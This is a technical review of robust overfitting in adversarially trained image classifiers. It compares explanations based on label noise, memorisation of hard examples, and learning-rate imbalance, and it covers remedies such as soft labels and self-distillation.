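Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented and named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the robust error on test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4%, while the error on perturbed training images kept falling.

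The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The final errors below are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the error on clean test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, even though the model became less robust.

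TRADES also overfits. Its robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%, even though it trains the model to match a soft label instead of a hard one. The published TRADES score came from a model saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best epoch, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% published for TRADES.

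Because the overfitting began just after the learning rate dropped, they tried four schedules that changed the rate more gradually. All four still overfitted, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, where they started at a rate of 0.01, overfitting began before any drop.

They also tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, a ResNet-18.

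| Method | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of parameters (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of parameters (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hides a random patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by a model | 40.2% | 47.1% |

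No method run to the end of training beat early stopping. The penalties and the two kinds of altered image were either too weak to prevent the overfitting or so strong that they held back learning. Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, gave a clear improvement. The final error with the extra images is high mainly because it swung widely from epoch to epoch.

### How label noise makes a model overfit

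Part of a model's test error comes from variance, which is how much its predictions depend on the particular training set. Label noise raises the variance of a model that fits individual labels.

Suppose two classes do not overlap and 10% of the training labels are flipped at random. A rule that gives each new input the label of its nearest training example will be wrong about 10% of the time. A rule that takes a majority vote among the five nearest examples will be wrong less than 1% of the time, because at least three of the five labels would have to be flipped. With correct labels, neither rule makes mistakes away from the boundary. Fitting every label exactly therefore causes these errors only when some labels are wrong.

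Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit individual exceptions. With noisy labels, the test error can therefore fall and then rise. In a large enough network it may eventually fall again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent, which Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, the output's sensitivity to small input changes also fell, rose and fell again. This suggests that the network first fits the wrong labels with sharp changes in its output and later fits them more smoothly, with less effect on its predictions for nearby inputs, which may help explain the second fall in test error.

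According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), earlier research found that more label noise produces a higher peak in the error. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no epoch-wise double descent on CIFAR-10 below 2.5% random label noise and a strong effect at 10% in wide networks. But when the researchers kept only the 100 largest principal components of the images (the patterns that account for most of the variation between them), the double descent disappeared even with 20% noisy labels. The network apparently needs fine detail in the images to fit the wrong labels.

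If wrong labels copied from the original images affect training the way random label errors do, at least a few percent of the labels would have to be wrong to cause robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of attacked test images invalid. That rate would be enough in a training set, but nobody has counted the invalid images in one.

The variance explanation also requires conflicting labels, and much of what Dong and colleagues count as label noise involves no conflict. In their symmetric example, every copy of the input keeps the same label. A nearest-neighbour rule trained on those copies would always give that label, so the 10% noise only makes the model too confident and adds no variance. Variance rises where examples with different labels are close together, as when an attack makes a cat look like a dog and the image, still labelled "cat", is close to images of real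 dogs. Attacks can cause such conflicts because they push examples of both classes towards the boundary between them. The average label mismatch does not measure how many conflicts there are.

### A second fall in robust error

Rice and colleagues had concluded that double descent was separate from robust overfitting. Among large networks, wider ones had lower robust error, but training for longer made networks of every size worse. Dong and colleagues replied that the earlier runs had ended too soon.

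They trained WideResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate. The robust error of a fairly large network, WRN-28-5, fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. Ordinary training with noisy labels depends on network size in the same way. On this view, robust overfitting is the middle part of a double descent that most experiments end too early to see.

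The second fall also occurred in other architectures and with learning rates that changed gradually. Dong and colleagues did not observe it within 1,000 epochs when the rate dropped abruptly, which is the schedule Rice and colleagues used in their main experiments and the one for which robust overfitting is best documented. Dong and colleagues suggested that the very low rate late in training delays the second fall, which is plausible.

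These runs answer the objection that robust overfitting cannot be part of a double descent. They are only indirect evidence that noisy labels cause robust overfitting, because they show only that its curve resembles the one noisy labels produce. Anything else that forces a network to memorise individual examples might produce a similar curve.

### Training on a frozen set of attacked images

To separate the perturbed images from the rest of adversarial training, Dong and colleagues made a fixed set of them:

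1. Train a ResNet-18 adversarially and stop at its most robust epoch.
2. Use it to attack 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images with ten-step PGD.
3. Keep the original labels and leave the images unchanged from then on.
4. Train a new WRN-28-5 on this set in the ordinary way for 1,000 epochs.

With a large perturbation budget such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted and then went through a double descent. The same training on the 5,000 original images did not cause overfitting, so the small dataset and the long training can't explain the result. An attack that keeps adapting to the model can't explain it either, because nothing attacked the new network while it trained. The cause must be in the perturbed images and their labels.

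However, 16/255 is twice the usual budget, and the examples from Addepalli and colleagues suggest that copied labels are more likely to be wrong at that budget. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about standard adversarial training.

As a control, Dong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images instead. They raised the noise to 80/255 to make the test error comparable to that after training on attacked images, and found no overfitting. Therefore, neither altering the images nor making the task harder is enough to cause overfitting.

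Dong and colleagues concluded that the difference lies in the labels, because Gaussian noise leaves the true label distribution intact. But Gaussian noise is also unrelated to the image's class or to any model, whereas an adversarial perturbation adds patterns that a trained network associates with another class. A new network can learn to use those patterns even if people cannot see them. Overfitting could come from the network memorising them on images whose labels people would still consider correct.

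Such strong noise probably also changes the label distribution. If 80/255 is the standard deviation, the noise shifts each pixel by about 64 levels out of 255 on average, which would probably make many objects in a 32-pixel-wide photograph harder to recognise. That loss of certainty is label noise by Dong and colleagues' definition, yet it did not cause overfitting. The control suggests that ambiguity alone is harmless and that any harm comes from labels that conflict with a recognisable pattern.

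A more direct test would keep the attacked images fixed and change only their labels. For example, researchers could train one network on the copied labels and another on labels that people gave to the attacked images. Dong and colleagues' remedy, which replaces the copied labels with a model's softer predictions, is closer to this test than the Gaussian control is.

### Smaller budgets and clearer images

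The noise bound links label noise to the perturbation budget and data quality. Dong and colleagues tested whether overfitting varies with the same two quantities. In adversarial training on 5,000 images, overfitting weakened as the budget shrank and disappeared at zero. This agrees with their theory, but most other explanations would predict it too, since a budget of zero is ordinary training.

For the second test, they needed a quality score for each training image, so they adversarially trained ten ResNet-18 networks from different random starting points and kept each at its most robust epoch. They based the score on the probabilities these networks gave the labelled class when the image was unperturbed. They avoided ordinary networks because those fit almost every training image with very high confidence, so the scores would have differed little. When they then trained on only the highest-scoring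 images at 8/255, robust overfitting faded.

A low score can mean that the image is ambiguous, as the theory requires, or that it is unusual, such as a clear photograph of a rare breed of dog taken from an odd angle. People would label that photograph with certainty, but a network may have to memorise it. Keeping only high-scoring images removes both kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether overfitting fades because the labels are more certain or because there is less to memorise. Human label distributions could distinguish ambiguous images from unusual ones, but CIFAR-10H has them only for test images.

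### An attacker that falls behind

A rival explanation concerns the balance between the attack and the model. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that CIFAR-10 models did not overfit if the learning rate never dropped, and that overfitting began immediately whenever it dropped. Larger drops caused more overfitting.

Their explanation involves non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class in natural images but that a small perturbation can reverse. An attack on a dog image adds non-robust features of another class, such as cat. At a high learning rate the model cannot memorise these altered images, so the attack keeps succeeding on some of them. At a low rate the model can memorise them, and it learns to associate those cat features with the label "dog". This false association later makes real cats easier to misclassify as dogs.

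Several results support this account. Wang and colleagues saved perturbed training images that fooled a model at epoch 60 and tested them on later versions of the model. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not dropped, but most of them correctly if it had. As the account predicts, if attacks before the drop often made a model mistake dogs in the training set for cats, the model more often mistook cats in the test set for dogs after the drop.

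This account has much in common with the label account. The copied label "dog" is wrong for the added cat features, even if the whole image still looks like a dog to people. Label mismatch would produce the same pattern of errors, because a dog image that now resembles a cat but is still labeled "dog" also teaches the model to call cats dogs. Wang and colleagues interpret soft labels as a way to correct the supervision of perturbed images. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the label has to be wrong by human standards.

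Wang and colleagues objected that theories based on memorisation or double descent cannot explain why adversarial training overfits while ordinary training hardly does. The objection is unfair to Dong and colleagues, who attribute the difference to perturbations that make correct labels wrong.

The effect of attack strength is a more serious problem for the label account. Wang and colleagues varied the perturbation budget from 0 to 20/255 and found that overfitting increased up to about 10/255 and then decreased. In another experiment, they raised the training budget above 8/255 after the learning rate dropped, and this reduced overfitting. Larger budgets should make more copied labels wrong, so if the number of wrong labels determined the amount of overfitting, overfitting should have kept increasing past 10/255 in the first experiment and increased in the second.

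The label account is consistent with these results if wrong labels do harm only once the model fits them. A stronger attack makes the training images harder to fit, so the model may memorise fewer wrong labels even if there are more of them. This also explains the timing of overfitting, because the labels are wrong from early on but the model can fit them only after the learning rate drops. On this version of the account, when overfitting occurs depends largely on the learning rate and the strength of the attack.

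The imbalance account is also incomplete. It can explain the results on the frozen set, where the attack never adapts and the model can easily memorise the added features. It can also explain why Gaussian noise, which adds no such features, did not cause overfitting. But it does not explain why robust error falls again after 1,000 epochs, which the link with noisy labels does predict.

The long runs also overfitted at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, although Wang and colleagues found no overfitting unless the learning rate dropped. One possible reason is that Dong and colleagues used no weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Without it, parameters tend to grow, so steps of the same size change them proportionally less. The effective learning rate may therefore have fallen even though the nominal rate stayed at 0.1.

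Wang and colleagues' training method, ReBAT, almost eliminates robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its final robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 51.22%, compared with 42.31% for ordinary adversarial training. This does not settle the dispute. ReBAT combines a smaller drop in the learning rate with a term that pulls the model's prediction on each perturbed image towards that of an averaged copy of the model. The copy's prediction acts as a soft label for the perturbed image, so ReBAT should also help if noisy labels cause robust overfitting.

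### Removing perturbations but keeping the images

If copied labels cause robust overfitting because perturbations make them wrong, removing the perturbations should reduce it. Yu, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective* (2023) by removing parts of the training data. An earlier version, *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), reports that robust overfitting remained severe when they removed only the perturbations, but was greatly reduced when they also removed the natural images. The natural images were the only difference between the two conditions, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the cause lies in those images.

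Training on unperturbed images sustained the overfitting. The noisy-label explanation does not predict this, because an unperturbed image has its original label, which is normally correct.

Another possible reason is that images without perturbations receive ordinary training, which gives a model almost no robustness. Perturbations can be removed from only part of the training set, since otherwise no adversarial training would be left, but a larger share of ordinary training could lower robust accuracy without any overfitting. Leaving the unperturbed images out altogether would avoid this loss.

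*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports a related experiment in which researchers removed images according to their loss during adversarial training. Removing large-loss images made almost no difference, but removing small-loss images eliminated robust overfitting. The result held across several datasets and networks. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a University of Sydney thesis, covers both kinds of removal and draws on the second for a training method that keeps the loss from falling too low.

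This result is compatible with the data-quality experiment, in which Dong and colleagues found that training on only the clearest images helped. The two seem to conflict because ambiguous images should usually have a large loss, but the experiments select images differently. The quality score stays fixed and comes from models stopped before they overfitted. The loss changes during training, and an image that the model has memorised has a small loss even if its label is wrong. Removing small-loss images therefore stops the model from fitting any label too closely, including the wrong ones. The small-loss experiment shows that overfitting requires very close fitting, which is consistent with both the label account and the imbalance account.

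### Overfitting without wrong labels

Theoretical work suggests that robust overfitting can occur without wrong labels. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) analyses inputs that combine a signal shared by the whole class with random noise specific to each input. A network can partly learn the signal and also memorise the noise in its training examples. The signal lets it classify clean test inputs correctly, but the memorised noise gives it no protection on new inputs, whose noise is different. This would explain why a model can keep its standard accuracy while its robust accuracy on new images lags.

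*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (ICML 2025) offers another explanation for robust overfitting. Early in adversarial training, models learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Later they rely more on features specific to one class, and robust overfitting follows. In this account, soft labels reduce overfitting because they help preserve the shared features. An improvement from soft labels therefore doesn't prove that the hard labels were wrong.

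Robust overfitting still has no agreed explanation. A short review in *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions the stability of training, the subsets of examples that drive overfitting and the limits of what networks can represent, but not label noise.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the most direct recent test. It distinguishes training images that teach a model robust patterns from "unlearnable" ones, which the model can fit only by memorising them. When the researchers gave the unlearnable images random labels, the model fitted nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the original labels. Random labels are mostly wrong, so overfitting should have worsened if it depended on the number of wrong labels. Either the original labels were already no more useful to the model than random ones when copied to the perturbed images,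 or memorising such images does the same damage whatever their labels are.

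## Memorising random labels and hard examples

Wrong labels can only cause overfitting in a network that manages to fit them. In ordinary training, networks do this easily, and they can reach almost perfect accuracy on training images with random labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network has to memorise each image separately. Adversarial training makes this harder, because the network must give the same random label to every permitted version of an image. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested whether networks can still do it. (They are a different group from Dong, Liu and Shang, who proved the noise bounds.)

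### Random labels under attack

The team gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a WideResNet against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training did not converge, but TRADES fitted almost every image, even under attack. The figures below are for TRADES without data augmentation or other regularisation.

| Training labels | Training accuracy, clean | Training accuracy, attacked | Test accuracy, clean | Test accuracy, attacked |
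|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |

A network trained on random labels classifies about 10% of clean test images correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes. Under attack, its accuracy is almost zero, because the attacker can nearly always find a nearby point where the network predicts a different class.

The two methods differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network designs, and with an ℓ2 budget, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. Dong, Xu and colleagues report that regularisation does not significantly affect the ability to memorise, but their figures are less clear. With random cropping, flipping and weight decay, robust training accuracy was 97.28% on true labels and 69.62% on random ones.

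TRADES can fit random labels at 8/255 because the perturbed versions allowed for different images rarely overlap. The closest training images from different classes are about 50/255 apart. At 32/255, the regions around the closest pairs overlap, and no network can classify every point in them correctly. Neither training method came close to 100% robust training accuracy at that budget, even with true labels. The team attributes this to unstable gradients, but overlap must account for at least a little of the shortfall.

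These results remove one objection to the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting. If perturbations make several percent of the copied labels wrong, a network of this size has more than enough capacity to memorise them. Ordinary adversarial training could fit partly random labels, and failed only when the share of random labels became very high (80% in one experiment). The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with that share, and test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong labels.

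Memorising random labels need not do lasting damage. Some networks first learned random labels with TRADES and then trained on the true ones. With data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, they reached nearly the same test accuracy as networks trained only on the true labels, but without these techniques they did worse.

### Why ordinary adversarial training did not converge

TRADES and ordinary adversarial training perform similarly on true labels, so the difference on random ones needs an explanation. Dong, Xu and colleagues rewrote the ordinary adversarial loss to make the two methods comparable:

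loss on x′ = loss on x + R

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the perturbed image, and R is the extra loss that the attack causes. TRADES also has a clean term and a robustness term, but the clean term has a much larger gradient early in training, so the network memorises the clean images first. Over the first 25 epochs, clean training accuracy rose while robust training accuracy did not. Later the robustness term dominated and extended each memorised label to the region around its image.

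Ordinary adversarial training has no such first stage. R matters from the start, and each image moves to a new position whenever the parameters change. Images of the same class still push the parameters in roughly the same direction if their labels are true, but not if the labels are random, so the instability probably does more harm with random labels.

The team's Theorem 1 limits how unstable the gradient can be. Suppose that moving the input by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most K. A perturbed image lies within ε of the clean one, so its gradient lies within εK of the clean gradient. For two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, these deviations can add up:

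change in adversarial gradient ≤ change in clean gradient + 2εK

If θ₁ and θ₂ are almost identical, the clean gradient hardly changes, but the adversarial gradient may still jump by up to 2εK. This can happen when a tiny change in the parameters makes a different perturbation within the budget the worst one.

The theorem allows for such jumps but doesn't show that they occur. It also can't explain why TRADES succeeds, because TRADES has a similar bound with a different constant. The measurements are more persuasive. When the researchers moved the parameters slightly in a random direction, the gradient of ordinary adversarial training changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed more smoothly. Ordinary adversarial training could fit random labels with a budget of 1/255 but not 2/255 or more, which is consistent with the 2εK term. Larger networks, a weaker attack and different optimisers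 did not help.

Ordinary adversarial training fitted the random labels when it started with only the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. This is the best evidence that it had failed earlier because it could not find a solution from a random start, not because the network was too small to represent one.

### The same images are hard for different networks

Dong, Xu and colleagues later argued that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard labels, which put all the probability on one class. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and the network should give their perturbed versions a low-confidence prediction. Hard labels train it to be certain instead. Late in training the network becomes certain by memorising these images, and its robustness on new images falls.

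As evidence, they reported that robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets in either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. Dong, Liu and Shang found a similar result, which most explanations of robust overfitting predict.

The other evidence is that the same images are hard for different networks. The team trained two networks of one design from different random starting points and ranked all the training images by their adversarial loss. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. For a WideResNet and a ResNet-18, the coefficient was 0.78, which corresponds to 89% of pairs.

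The same examples tend to be hard for different networks, so difficulty mostly doesn't depend on the particular training run. But this doesn't show that the hard examples have wrong labels, because unusual images with correct labels would also be hard for every network.

The team also printed some of the images with the highest loss and described them as difficult to recognise, with labels that may be wrong. This supports the claim that the dataset itself is mislabelled, but the team's claim, stated in a footnote, was that the labels are noisy when used in adversarial training. If the original photographs are unrecognisable, much of the mismatch existed before any attack.

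### Learnable and unlearnable training images

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* defines this shared difficulty using 60 trained models. The paper studies distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's output probabilities. The researchers used six training methods: ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from four different robust teachers. They ran each method from ten random starting points and kept each model at its most robust epoch. An image is learnable if all 60 models classify it correctly and unlearnable if all 60 get it wrong.

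The table gives the size of each set for four network designs, from the smallest to the largest. The last column gives the number of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images that remain.

| Network | Unlearnable | Learnable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

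About 10% of the training set is unlearnable for a ResNet-18. At least 70% of those images are learnable for the larger WRN-34-10, because its whole unlearnable set is much smaller. The researchers conclude that the images are not corrupt and that small networks cannot represent the robust patterns in them.

The counts don't establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the training label, which a larger network can achieve by memorising. The results for separate training methods suggest that some memorising happens even at the most robust epoch. With ordinary adversarial training, the number of images that all ten models got wrong fell from 13,898 for MobileNet-V2 to 2,608 for WRN-34-10. With one of the four teachers, it fell only from 11,926 to 9,682. That teacher was very uncertain about unlearnable images, so its students were under little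 pressure to memorise them. The learnable set also doesn't grow with network size, though one would expect it to if larger networks learned robust patterns in more of the images.

### Overfitting in a model with correct labels

The study's theory shows how unlearnable images could cause robust overfitting when every label is right. Each artificial input consists of several patches, one containing a signal that reveals the class and the others containing random noise. The signal is u in learnable inputs and v in unlearnable ones. Both signals are equally reliable, but the student can detect only u.

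1. The student learns u, and its loss on learnable inputs falls almost to zero. Those inputs then have little further effect on training.
2. The loss on unlearnable inputs stays high because the student cannot see v.
3. The student can lower that loss only by memorising the noise in the other patches.
4. At test time, an attacker adds the memorised noise to a new input, where it overpowers u.

The robust test error, measured only on learnable inputs, approaches zero when the student trains without unlearnable inputs. Including them in training raises the error to at least about one half, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. Memorising the unlearnable inputs therefore damages predictions that the student would otherwise get right.

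Using a teacher's predictions as targets changes step 3. Suppose the student outputs 0 for an unlearnable input, which gives each class a probability of 0.5. The gradient with respect to that output is the predicted probability minus the target. With a hard label, the target is 1, so the gradient is −0.5 and the student keeps changing. If the teacher also cannot detect v, its target is 0.5, so the gradient is zero and does not push the student to memorise the label. A teacher that can detect v gives a target close to 1, which has nearly the same effect as a hard label, so a more capable teacher can be worse for a weak student.

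The theory makes strong simplifications. The training attack may alter only the signal patch, while the test-time attack may alter the whole input. A training attack that also changed the noise would discourage the student from relying on it. The researchers regard the restriction as an idealisation that makes the failure more telling, but it may also make memorisation easier than it is in practice. The theorem also covers only a handful of unlearnable inputs, whose number can grow no faster than the logarithm of the input's dimension, whereas a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has thousands.

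### Uncertain teachers and robust students

To test the theory on photographs, the researchers built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As the share rose, ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 overfitted more, and so did distillation from a teacher that was confident about those images. When the teacher was uncertain about them, the student's robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. Its robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if it was leaving some images unlearned.

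They then compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one under five distillation methods. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes, and its maximum for ten classes is about 2.3 nats.

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's standard accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
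| Student's robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in student's robust accuracy from its peak (percentage points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of method. Across a wider collection of public models, a teacher's entropy on unlearnable images predicted its student's robustness, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust students. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* therefore recommends choosing teachers by their entropy on these images. A single adversarially trained network is enough to find a workable set of them.

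However, the two teachers differ in more than their treatment of unlearnable images. The confident one is a larger network trained on 100 million generated images, while the uncertain one was itself trained by distillation and may also make softer predictions on other images. A cleaner experiment would use a single teacher and change its outputs only on the unlearnable images.

A confident teacher is also a problem for the label-mismatch account. In the theory, the teacher that can detect v gives the correct label with justified confidence, and the student still overfits. Overfitting depends on whether the student can learn the label from a robust pattern, so even a label that fits the perturbed image perfectly can do harm.

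### Random labels on the hardest images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much the labels of hard images matter. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained new networks with the 5,000 hardest images unchanged, randomly relabelled or removed. The table shows the final results for ordinary adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured by A³, an attack designed for reliable evaluation.

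| The 5,000 hardest images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Compared with removing the images, keeping them with their original labels lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and keeping them with random labels lowered it by 3.1. About nine in ten random labels are wrong, so roughly 4,500 wrong labels did only slightly more harm than the original labels. The drops were similar with TRADES, at 2.1 and 2.6 points. By contrast, giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest images made robust accuracy decline throughout training.

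This result partly supports the claim that copied labels act as noisy labels. The original labels on these images help robustness no more than random ones, and the network would be more robust without them. But we can't tell from robust accuracy alone whether the original labels were wrong, or were right but could only be memorised.

Standard accuracy was 4.5 points lower with random labels than with the original ones. If most of the original labels had been wrong, random ones should not have been so much worse. The original labels therefore contain information about the images, which the network can use on clean inputs but not under attack.

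Lee and colleagues also compared networks trained on the 5,000 hardest images with networks that had not seen them. The first group reached up to 100% robust accuracy on these images, and the second scored about 0%. They took this as a sign of pure memorisation, since networks still did fairly well on easy images they had not trained on. The selection explains part of the gap, because the hardest images are by definition the ones that networks tend to get wrong. The 100% is more informative than the 0%, since it shows that the network did eventually fit these images.

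Their theory resembles that of *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. Normal examples have a robust feature, while hard examples have only non-robust features and a "memorisation feature" that seems robust in training but isn't on new data. With m normal examples and n hard ones, the trained classifier weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n, so adding hard examples shifts weight away from the robust feature.

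Most of the theory's conclusion is already contained in its definition of a hard example. The proof that accuracy on normal examples falls also needs a bias term, a constant added to the classifier's score. Without one, n has no effect on those examples, because they lack the memorisation feature and changing the scale of the score does not change its sign. The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot alter that feature in normal examples. If the attacker could, accuracy under attack would fall even without the bias term, which seems a more natural explanation for the drop.

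### Softer labels for harder images

Removing hard images has a cost. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, but standard accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. The best number to remove also varied with the perturbation budget. Their alternative, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps every image and softens its label according to its difficulty:

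1. Train for 90 epochs with hard labels and count how often the network misclassifies each clean image.
2. Rescale the counts to a difficulty score s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
3. Give the labelled class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

For CIFAR-10, they set λ to 0.5. The easiest images keep their hard labels, while the hardest get 0.5 for the labelled class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine. The labelled class gets about 0.9 on average, so they compared DPLS with uniform smoothing that gives the labelled class 0.9 for every image.

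| Robust accuracy (A³) | Hard labels | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

DPLS did best on all four datasets and hardly changed standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 (87.13%). Uniform smoothing is the most useful comparison because its average amount of smoothing on CIFAR-10 is about the same, so almost all of the gain there came from smoothing the labels of hard images more. The SVHN result needs some caution because DPLS scored 76.53% against PGD but only 42.01% against A³, which suggests that the softer labels partly hid the gradients that PGD uses.

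The pattern fits the theorem of Dong, Liu and Shang, in which ambiguous images have the largest mismatch, but memorisation alone could also explain it. DPLS measures difficulty on clean images, so it does not account for how an attack changes a particular image, and the softened label does not indicate which other class the image might resemble.

### Three reasons an image can be hard

Networks may find an image hard for reasons that have very different consequences for its label.

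- The original may be ambiguous, so that a hard label does not fit it even before the attack.
- The perturbation may change the class, so that the label fits the original but not the perturbed version.
- The image may be rare but clear, such as a cat seen from directly above. The label fits both versions, but the network has too few similar examples, or too little capacity, to learn a robust pattern.

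An attack creates label mismatch only when it changes an image's true class or, to a lesser degree, shifts its true class probabilities. If the original image was already ambiguous, the mismatch is ordinary label noise in the dataset. An image that is rare but clear has no mismatch.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of which reason is most common. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, with different perturbation budgets, and measured standard accuracy on the test set.

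| Training budget | 10,000 easiest | 10,000 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46% | 77.60% |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% |

In ordinary training, the network learned almost as much from the hardest images as from the easiest. That would be surprising if most of the hardest images were unrecognisable or mislabelled, so probably only a minority were ambiguous before they were perturbed. The highest-loss images that Dong, Xu and colleagues printed may be extreme cases.

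A perturbation budget of 2/255 reduced accuracy by 32 points for the hardest images but by only 3 for the easiest. A change of two brightness levels out of 255 is very unlikely to turn a cat into a dog for a human viewer, so changes of class cannot explain most of the 32-point drop. Most likely, the network relied on patterns that even a tiny perturbation can reverse. Many of the hardest images are probably rare but clear to a person. Changes of class could contribute more at 8/255, where people do see new classes in some attacked images.

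The gains from DPLS support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points at 8/255, 2.1 at 4/255 and 1.5 at 2/255. The gain should have nearly disappeared at 2/255 if DPLS worked mainly by correcting labels that the attack had made wrong. A label of 0.5 is less accurate than a hard label for a rare but clear image, but it may still improve robustness by removing the pressure to memorise.

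Human labels could separate the three reasons directly. If people disagree about the clean version of an unlearnable image, the original is ambiguous. If they agree on the clean version but choose another class for the perturbed one, the attack has changed the class. If they give both versions the original label, the image is clear and the problem is in the network. Labelling both versions of the 5,217 images that are unlearnable for a ResNet-18 would mean labelling 10,434 pictures, about as many as people labelled for CIFAR-10H.

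## Replacing the copied label with a softer one

Lee and colleagues based their softer labels on the clean images, whereas Dong and colleagues computed a new label from each perturbed image. With these new labels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.25 percentage points after its peak, instead of 5.93. Dong and colleagues took this as support for their view that wrong labels cause robust overfitting. However, a method that deliberately gives images wrong labels works nearly as well, so the improvement may not come from more accurate labels.

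### Computing the new label

The method is a form of distillation in which the teacher and student have the same design, known as self-distillation.

1. Train the teacher with ordinary adversarial training.
2. While training the student, attack each image x as usual to get x′.
3. Run the teacher on x′ and divide its raw scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities.
4. Mix these probabilities with the copied hard label.
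5. Train the student on x′ with the mixed label.

If zⱼ is the teacher's raw score for class j, the scaled probabilities are

f(x′; T)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

and the new label is

λ · f(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · (copied label)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. The student trains on only the copied label when λ = 0 and only the teacher's probabilities when λ = 1.

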